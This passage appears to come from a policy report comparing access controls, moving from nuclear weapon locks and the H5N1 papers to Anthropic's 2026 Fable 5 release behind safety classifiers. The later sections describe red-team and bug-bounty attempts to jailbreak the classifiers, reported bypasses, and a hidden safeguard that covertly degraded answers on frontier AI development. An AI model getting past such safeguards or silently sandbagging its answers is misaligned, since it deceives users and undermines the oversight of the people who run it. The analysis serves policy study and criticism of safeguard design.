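The lock also didn't settle whether allies should share in the decision to use the weapons. It let the United States stop an ally from firing, but gave allies no power to stop the United States and no say in when Washington would release a code. Kennedy told his defense secretary to consult the secretary of state about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies. The lock also had no effect on weapons that allies might get from other countries. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces in Europe, told the committee that the United States had a complete veto over allied purchases of American missiles. He expected to lose some of that control if allies could turn to the British or the French instead.

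The committee had wanted locks, but it objected when Kennedy extended them to weapons that only Americans held, such as those on ships. Holifield wanted locks only where foreign custody created a risk. He said some of the president's advisers cared more about treating U.S. allies uniformly. The dispute was about whom to trust, and engineers could build the locks for either policy.

Lemnitzer objected that communications might fail in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops could be left with weapons they were unable to use. "We can be disarmed in effect," he said. The committee had its own reason to take this seriously, because it had found one base that relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. A lock that stays shut after a lawful order fails in the same way as a classifier that blocks a legitimate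 user.

A better lock could bring practice closer to the law, but it couldn't settle the legal question of whether a bomb aboard an allied aircraft was in American possession. Three months after Kennedy's order, Holifield was still complaining that officials were evading the custody law while most of Congress thought it was working as written. He thought Congress should consider changing the law openly rather than let an "illegal fiction" develop.

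According to Bellovin, the generals dropped their opposition when they saw that locks would let them station small nuclear weapons near the front line with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. So the locks reduced the danger from each weapon but made commanders more willing to put weapons in dangerous places. An estimate of a safeguard's benefit should include both effects.

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme ahead of other work, but installation was slow. Bellovin found that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and that in 1981 half the locks in use were still mechanical combination locks.

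### The dispute over eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear codes concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Air Force had set the unlocking code to eight zeros because it worried more about delays to a launch than about an unauthorised one. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military told Congress that crews had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

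Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. A technical manual in force in 1973 gave eight zeros as the normal setting of the code switches in the launch centre. The manual alone doesn't show what crews did during a launch, but the launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. Blair also quoted the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which described a plan to end crews' ability to launch independently by removing the enabling code from the launch centres and sending it with the launch order. This implies that the launch centres already held the code. The Air Force's denial and Blair's memory still conflict on the exact digits, but these documents make it hard to believe that crews needed a code from outside before 1977.

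The command made the change because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crew members and to let one of the two people on duty sleep. This meant relaxing the rule that two people had to watch each other, so it needed a stronger lock to make up for the weaker human check.

Blair's story is less damaging to Kennedy's programme than it first appears, because Blair confused two devices, as Bellovin (2004) pointed out in *The secret code is 00000000*. A permissive action link is inside the weapon, whereas the Minuteman switches controlled the missile that carried it. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in NATO, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on the Minuteman missiles until a feasibility report was ready. Bellovin also argued that the NATO locks were meant to deal with physical capture and had nothing to do with American launch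 officers. Wiesner's list suggests a somewhat wider purpose, since it includes unauthorised use by American forces.

A lock can enforce an authority that already exists. American law already reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, and locks helped enforce this at a base in Turkey. But a Minuteman crew that had the code could ignore that authority despite the lock. A lock also cannot ensure that the person in authority decides well. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, argued for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause. A code cannot provide that constraint if the president is entitled to release it.

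The Soviet Union relied on people instead. Bellovin recounts that the United States offered the Soviets the lock technology in 1971, and that they declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". The military, the security service and a political officer all had to take part.

### The bird flu papers

In the bird flu dispute, officials had a fairly clear idea of who should get the dangerous information but had no organisation that could give it to them. H5N1 influenza rarely passes between people but often kills those who catch it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013.

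Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam separately produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic strain, and it did not kill the ferrets. Fouchier worked with H5N1 itself and found that five genetic changes were enough to let it spread this way. Scientists had already seen each change in nature, but not all five together. Public health officials might watch for the combination as an early warning, but someone else might try to reproduce it.

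Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government had funded both studies through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which did not recognise the danger in the results until the papers reached the journals. By then it was too late to change the experiments, so the argument was about who could read the papers.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed the papers that autumn. The NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on 20 December, reported that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government was working on a way to give those details securely to people with a legitimate need.

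Cutting the methods from the papers, as the plan proposed, resembles a technical safeguard, because every reader would get the same shortened version. The plan also called for supplying the methods to selected scientists, which would have been an access decision. The government could not compel the journals to cut anything, so the cuts depended on the access system. California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research* reports that Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal would probably comply if the government created an access system for legitimate researchers.

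No such system existed. About five years earlier, John Steinbruner and his colleagues at the University of Maryland had studied a similar scenario and concluded that the government would need such a system. They told the board, to no effect. When the need arose, the board's acting chair, Paul Keim, said that working out how to distribute the information was "not our job", according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

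Building the system in a few months proved too hard. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in dozens of countries qualified and make sure they kept the methods secret. A group of experts that the WHO convened in February 2012 found that international agreements and national laws were obstacles. Under one agreement, countries share samples of flu viruses and in return receive some of the benefits of research on them. A country that had supplied samples might stop if the United States decided which of that country's scientists could see the results. The group recommended publishing both papers in full.

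American export law made any future attempt even harder. The Congressional Research Service explains that basic research is exempt from export controls only if the government doesn't require a security review before publication. If the government made such a review a condition of funding, the results could therefore come under export control, and even a foreign colleague in the same American laboratory might need a licence to see them.

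### The reversal of March 2012

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

The majority thought the revised papers would not allow anyone to misuse the research in the near future, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the results could help countries where H5N1 was common to watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling", and they doubted that existing surveillance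 could make much use of the mutations in time to stop an outbreak.

Both sides wanted the access system that the government had promised in December. The majority expected more research very soon that only certain scientists and health officials should see, and the board urged the government to build a secure way to share it. One board member, Michael Osterholm, accused the NIH of "kicking the can down the road". The agency replied that it was still working on the system, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

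The board reversed itself partly because no system existed for sharing the methods with only selected readers. The authors had also clarified their results, and the board had heard a classified briefing. It never said how much weight it gave to each consideration. Without such a system, the choice was between publishing the methods for everyone and withholding them from the health officials who might need them. An access rule fails when no institution can run it, even if nearly everyone involved supports it.

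The failure also led the editors of *Nature* to rule out cutting key details from any future paper or sharing them only with selected readers. The US government concentrated on finding dangerous projects earlier. Under a policy issued on the eve of the March meeting, the NIH reviewed 785 projects on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins and identified ten that needed special precautions, seven of them on influenza. Reviewing projects early gives officials more options than reviewing a finished manuscript, but it still doesn't provide a way to share sensitive results with some people and not others.

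### The Dutch export licence

Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, accepted the board's new advice for the US government but noted that Fouchier's work was also subject to Dutch law. Unlike the American board, the Dutch government could enforce its decision. It treated publication in *Science* as an export under a 2009 European regulation meant to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015). Fouchier therefore needed a licence to submit the final paper abroad.

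Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* puts the possible penalties at six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. He then applied under protest, and CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that he had the licence by 27 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The European Society for Virology blames the licence for the delay between the two papers, although the American board had also asked for more changes to Fouchier's paper than to Kawaoka's.

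The licensing office had the legal powers and staff that the American plan lacked, but it could not limit access to selected readers either. It could decide whether Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, but once the paper was published, every reader of the journal would have the methods. Export control works better when the exporter can keep supplying one customer and refuse another, as the developer of a hosted AI model can.

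Dutch scientists could at least challenge the rule in court, unlike the NSABB's advice. Erasmus Medical Center sued because it thought scientific research should not need an export licence. The European rules exempt basic research but cover applied research, so a dispute over which studies they covered was likely. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem upheld the licence requirement, ruling that publishing without a licence would have broken European rules on biological weapons, as DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reports. Similar Dutch studies would then have needed licences too, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on 15 July 2015, when Fouchier's methods had been in print for three years.

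## Claude Fable 5: general release behind classifiers

The developer of a hosted model can give one person access and refuse another, which the Dutch licensing office could not do with readers of Fouchier's methods. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. It hoped to offer the same level of capability to all its users once it had developed "new safeguards that were strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". On 9 June it announced that the safeguards were ready and launched Fable 5 for everyone, alongside Mythos 5 for approved partners.

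Anthropic both set this condition and judged whether it was met. The announcement gives no figure for what counts as reliable. The condition covers only prevention, so meeting it would not settle who should get the capabilities that the classifiers block.

In cybersecurity those capabilities are considerable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test of turning known crashes in the Firefox web browser into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8, the model that answers when Fable 5 is blocked, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic ran the test without some of Firefox's usual defences, so neither model would do as well against a real browser, but the gap between them gives some idea of what an attacker would gain by getting past the classifiers.

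### How Fable 5 handles a cybersecurity request

The cybersecurity safeguard follows the two-stage design by Cunningham and colleagues. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier. The combined results determine whether the service blocks an exchange. To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks generated by its own automated systems. It gave more weight to long tasks, in which the model works through many steps on its own, because large-scale abuse depends on them.

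When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a far better experience than a refusal, which is probably true for someone whose harmless question set off the classifier. The switch helps professional security testers less, because Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards. Anthropic advised these testers to apply to its Cyber Verification Program, since fuller use of even the weaker model required vetting.

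After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block, sorted into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5 should block all of them.
- High-risk dual-use work includes developing exploits and breaking into a system to test it. Security professionals do this every day, but Fable 5 should block it too.
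- Low-risk dual-use work includes finding flaws that other available models can already find. Fable 5 should allow much of it, though it still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign work includes debugging, installing security updates and responding to an attack. Any block here is probably a mistake.

Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and some AI research.

A classifier can judge a request for ransomware from its text alone, because almost any answer would be dangerous. But Anthropic writes that whether high-risk dual-use work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. The company expected to block such work "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". It therefore treated the classifier in this category as a temporary substitute for deciding who should have access.

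The blocks on low-risk and benign work come from the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wide margin catches more harmful requests that look almost harmless. It also makes small jailbreaks less useful, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier can make only requests that are unlikely to do damage. Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other capabilities widely.

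The last layer is the record of past traffic. Suppose that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and that each miss is independent of the others. An attacker who tries 100 times then has about a 63% chance ($1-0.99^{100}$) of getting at least one answer. One answer is rarely enough for an attack, but a developer needs to notice repeated attempts. Anthropic keeps a 30-day record of traffic for this purpose, including traffic from business customers who reach the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on this data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

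### What the tests found

Anthropic's early figures showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks and covers biology, chemistry and copying as well as cybersecurity, so it is not a false-positive rate.

When no one tried to evade them, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. They did so after an average of 27 turns, in tasks that allowed up to 300.

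Several groups then tried to defeat the safeguards, mostly on realistic attack tasks that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic reported these results:

| Who ran the test | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with an automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns on each short task | The attacker completed 5% of the tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
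| Gray Swan and Anthropic, public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5 | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, and two that each worked on one task |
| Gray Swan and Anthropic, private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Partial progress towards a universal jailbreak |
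| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one earlier attack, and about five on another approach | One exploit for a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No answers to single harmful requests |

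A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic's launch announcement cited more than 1,000 hours of bounty work as evidence for Fable 5's classifiers, but the system card shows that nearly all of that work tested Opus 4.8 with a similar probe and the same classifier. Anthropic also states that participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. The bounty is therefore useful evidence about the design, but weaker evidence about Fable 5 than readers might assume from the 1,000-hour figure.

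The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made the most progress against the launch safeguards. Within hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that these were interim results from a short period, and that the time its testers needed did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models.

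The tests suggest that the safeguards hold better on long tasks than on short questions. 10a Labs found that the classifiers reacted to an operation's overall pattern once enough of its pieces had appeared together, and Anthropic had weighted the training towards long tasks. Prioritising long tasks is sensible if the main danger is an AI system that conducts whole attacks, but it offers less protection against a skilled attacker who needs only one answer.

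Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to hold forever. It aimed to make any remaining jailbreak take enough time and resources that it could respond before anyone used it on a large scale. That aim is reasonable, but a lower standard than reliably preventing misuse.

Reports of bypasses came almost at once. The security writer Schneier (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and issued the export control order that took both models offline.

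Anthropic replied that the Amazon result showed nothing unique to Fable 5. In its own tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic classed this as a minor jailbreak, one that reached only into the safety margin. It distinguished this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous task, and from a universal jailbreak, which it said nobody had found for Fable 5 by 30 June. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models and the report could check it. Schneier's point also holds, since somebody did get past the restriction, and the disagreement is over how much that matters.

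### When a request is worth blocking

A developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the service blocks it. The earlier cost comparison for a group of senders also works for a single request. Let $p$ be the probability that the request is an attempt at misuse, given everything the classifier can read. With $H$ again the harm averted and $B$ the benefit lost, blocking has the better expected result when

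$$pH > (1-p)B.$$

Adding $pB$ to both sides gives $p(H+B) > B$, so the developer should block whenever

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 1%, so the developer should block a request that is 98% likely to be innocent. A larger safety margin means a lower threshold, which makes sense only if the ratio of $H$ to $B$ is higher. Anthropic's choice of margin therefore implied a judgment about that ratio.

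Fallback changes the meaning of both $B$ and $H$. A blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so $B$ is only what Fable 5's answer would have added. An attacker gets the Opus answer too, so $H$ is only the additional harm that Fable 5 would have made possible.

Suppose, for illustration, that users send 10 million requests and that 1 in 10,000 is malicious, or 1,000 in total. Suppose also that the classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones.

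| | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 990 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests | 499,950 | 9,499,050 |

The classifier stops 990 malicious requests and blocks about 500,000 legitimate ones. Malicious requests are so rare that they make up only about 0.2% of blocked requests, even though the classifier catches nearly all of them. Using this classifier is better than using none when $990H > 499{,}950B$, which means that stopping one malicious request must be worth more than the benefit lost by blocking about 505 legitimate ones.

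Two people could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about whether to use the classifier. Someone who thinks $H$ is 1,000 times $B$ will want it, while someone who thinks $H$ is 100 times $B$ will not. They could learn from more testing how often the classifier is wrong, but not how many delayed repairs are as bad as one attack on a hospital.

The average also doesn't show how the trade-off differs within the safety margin. Suppose the margin accounts for 300,000 of the blocked legitimate requests but only 10 of the blocked malicious ones. Blocking the margin is then worthwhile only if $H$ is more than 30,000 times $B$, while about 204 times would be enough to justify the remaining blocks. Running the classifier could therefore be justified even if the developer had set the margin too wide.

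Part of $H$ is a matter of fact. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before then would have been very dangerous. The same jailbreak would not help an attacker today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. As other models improve, blocking Fable 5 averts less harm, so a block that made sense in June may not make sense a year later.

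The rest depends on how someone weighs harm to strangers against losses to users, and in cybersecurity those groups overlap. If the classifier stops an engineer from finding a flaw in a hospital's software, the block also puts patients at risk, because a criminal may later find the flaw with another tool. A developer who counts only customer annoyance in $B$ will therefore set the threshold too low.

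Anthropic made these judgements for Fable 5. It published the categories and invited criticism, so outsiders can see roughly where the line is, but they have no vote on it and no body to appeal to. Anthropic doesn't argue for keeping this arrangement, and in June it called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

### What general release gave people, and what they complained about

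The best argument for classifiers is that they restrict access by task rather than by the user's status. Before 9 June, only Anthropic's listed partners could use a Mythos-class model, even for work unrelated to hacking. Afterwards, a two-person company could use Fable 5 on the same terms as a bank, without having to prove its nationality, hold a professional certificate or know anyone at Anthropic. Fable 5 also cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

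Anthropic says that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the 95% of sessions without a fallback, so the safeguards did not limit most work. The payments company Stripe reported that the model made a change throughout a 50-million-line program in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Stripe chose to report that result and Anthropic chose to publish it, so it is hardly typical. But limiting access to approved cyber defenders would have denied such gains to everyone else for no security reason.

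Vetting can also shut out trustworthy people who lack the right papers, as Wybitul acknowledges, whereas a classifier treats their requests like anyone else's.

Defenders complained about this equal treatment. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine tasks to Opus 4.8. According to longform.social, these included responding to security incidents, detecting attacks and basic forensic work. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so at least some of these blocks were false positives by the company's definition. Lee was describing his first trials, and one expert's experience can't show how common the problem was. It does show that a product can often fail the people who defend computer systems even when the average is under 5%.

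Business customers had a different objection, because the 30-day record applied to their data too. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* told companies that Anthropic keeps some data beyond the 30 days, and that a White House order on sharing new models with the government had brought safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility". Forrester raised this as a possibility but gave no evidence that officials had read anyone's traffic. Still, the record is a drawback of choosing classifiers over vetting, because a company that doesn't know who its users are has more reason to keep what they write.

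Anthropic changed course in response to the complaint. In September it announced a system for large customers that would store the data in cloud infrastructure the customers control, and it planned to roll the system out later in the year, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

### How the line moved after June

Fable 5 came back online on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Legitimate users therefore lost some of the model's usefulness to block a technique that, by Anthropic's own account, was minor and gave attackers nothing new. The change may have been worthwhile as a way to restore access for everyone, but that benefit came from satisfying the government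 and would not appear in $H$.

Anthropic relaxed the safeguards again in Fable 5.1, released in September. ITPro reports that Anthropic claimed a 60% reduction in false positives on cybersecurity requests. In the illustrative example, a 60% cut would leave about 200,000 legitimate requests blocked instead of 500,000. If the classifier still caught 990 malicious requests, $H$ would have to exceed about 202 times $B$ instead of 505. Better engineering therefore makes the classifier acceptable to more people, although they can still disagree about the ratio of $H$ to $B$.

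Anthropic also changed what the classifiers are meant to block. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, any user may now ask Fable to look for flaws in source code, the readable form in which programmers write software. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This is a clever way to infer something about a user from the text of a request, but it works less well for defenders who have to check a product bought from another company without its source code.

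Anthropic still kept a wider margin because, it said, the underlying model's cyber capability had increased. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 98% of the Firefox attempts. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5, a less capable model that Anthropic also sells to the public.

Outside testers found that the new version held up about as well. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers got an exploit in four sessions, but only with help from a less capable model. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. The results are not fully independent, because Anthropic paid some of these testers and decided which of their successes its policy permitted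 anyway.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. This 60% figure counts all blocks, whereas the one from September counted only false positives. The difference may be small in practice, because nearly every block is a false positive if malicious requests are as rare as in the example above.

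Anthropic says the safeguards remain as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks it removed prevented very little. That would support the users who complained in June, though Anthropic could reasonably answer that it needed months of real traffic to learn which blocks were unnecessary.

Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, points out that the 55% figure comes from the company's trials and doesn't predict how often any particular user will be blocked. He also mentions an independent test in which a request for a plan to make an application more secure went to the fallback model. For cybersecurity, that model was still Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had by then released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If the fallback stays the same while Fable improves, each false positive will leave the user with a model further behind Fable.

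General release and vetting have meanwhile expanded together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the safeguards made it possible to offer Fable to all users, and also invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos. The classifiers have replaced vetting for the large majority of uses, but a defender who wants the full model for work they block still needs Anthropic's approval.

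OpenAI's Daybreak programme makes a similar division. The companies' safeguards are hard to compare because the industry has no agreed measure of jailbreak severity. Anthropic is drafting one with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A common scale could help companies and governments agree on $H$, but the draft doesn't measure the legitimate work that a developer blocks in response to a jailbreak.

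## Claude Fable 5's limits on AI research and on copying the model

Users get a notice when a classifier sends their cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, but at launch Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave no notice. If someone asked for help building the most advanced language models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer worse. The company disclosed this in one passage of a 319-page system card. Researchers noticed within hours, and a day later Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, though it kept the restriction.

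Anthropic disclosed from the start that a related classifier blocks distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Both safeguards limit who can use Fable 5 to build something that competes with it.

### How the hidden safeguard worked

Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but the software developer Simon Willison had already copied it onto his blog. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the safeguard as applying to "requests targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). The examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of specialised AI chips.

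Some press accounts described a silent switch to a weaker model, but the passage rules that out. Fable 5 itself gave the answer, and Anthropic listed several methods for weakening it. One was to change the user's prompt before it reached the model. Another was to add a steering vector while the model was working. If a list of numbers $h$ represents the model's internal state at some point, the service replaces it with

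$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with some behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The last method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone. The passage does not give the size of the loss in quality.

Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic treated as possible signs of distress in the model. The company reports that the version it launched did not increase those signs.

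Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The revised card gives no estimate. The 0.03% is an average over everyone who uses the model, so the share would have been higher for the affected organisations. If they sent only an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30% or more of their answers. AI developers probably send much more than average. If the affected organisations accounted for 1% of all traffic, about 3% of their answers would have been weakened.

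### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might speed up AI development as a whole. The company worried in particular about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it said it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical safeguard would also work against people willing to break the terms.

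In a post from its ClaudeDevs account, which frb reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguards. It said users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and therefore release the model quickly with very few false positives.

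The reasoning is sound but limited. An attacker who gets a notice after every block can reword the request until the notices stop. Without notices, the attacker has to work out whether each answer is any good, perhaps by running an expensive training job.

Honest users have the same problem, however. Let $n_h$ be the number of harmless requests that a hidden safeguard affects and $n_v$ the larger number that a visible one would block. As before, $B$ is the benefit a user loses by not getting Fable 5's full answer. A user who doesn't know about the loss may also act on the bad answer, at an extra cost $E$. Other users, whose answers are fine, start to doubt them, at a total cost $D$. The hidden safeguard is better for legitimate users only if

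$$n_h(B+E) + D < n_vB.$$

Suppose a hidden safeguard affects 1,000 harmless requests and a visible one would block 5,000. Anthropic's argument is based on the benefit to the 4,000 users who would get a full answer only with the hidden safeguard. But that benefit has to outweigh the harm from 1,000 answers that people wrongly trusted, plus the doubt among everyone else who works on AI.

That doubt appeared immediately. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5's filters were already catching its work on running models on graphics chips, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. Since the hidden safeguard gave no notice, the firm may have encountered a different classifier, but it had no easy way to find out.

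### Two days of criticism

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned", meaning that it doesn't do what people intend. The model was doing what its developer had designed it to do, so the deception was the company's, but a user can't tell that from the answer. The company's own system card lists undermining research at other AI developers among the risks from a misaligned model.

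Lambert found the cyber and biology classifiers frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He asked why AI research could not have a visible classifier too.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from people who usually sympathised with Anthropic, including AI safety experts and former employees. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" had strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined Fable 5 becoming "a bit dumb" when someone needed AI for research on Alzheimer's disease. His example goes beyond the policy's stated scope, since most medical researchers don't build pretraining pipelines, though those who train their own large models might have had reason to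 worry.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. He pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use the leading model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. If it wanted to slow AI down, he argued, it should let others use the model for that research and abstain itself, and then the frontier would by definition not advance. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a close rival with access to Fable 5 might overtake Anthropic. Howard's criticism of Anthropic's position is stronger, because a concern about the overall pace of AI development applies to Anthropic's own research too, unless its safeguards make that research safer than other people's.

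In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safety commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the restriction, writing that Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" for not wanting others to develop frontier models with Fable or Mythos.

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to make its limits on frontier development requests visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told reporters. In Anthropic's apps, these requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. The API would block them and give a reason, and customers could choose to have an Opus model answer instead. Anthropic warned that the visible version would cause more false positives while it improved the classifier.

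AI models are easier to evaluate when their safeguards act visibly. On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, safeguards blocked Fable 5 in 20.9% of its trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Anthropic could publish that comparison because it can count the fallbacks to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 had secretly weakened its answers instead, outside testers could not have counted them. Even so, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its safeguards interfered.

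### The classifier against distillation

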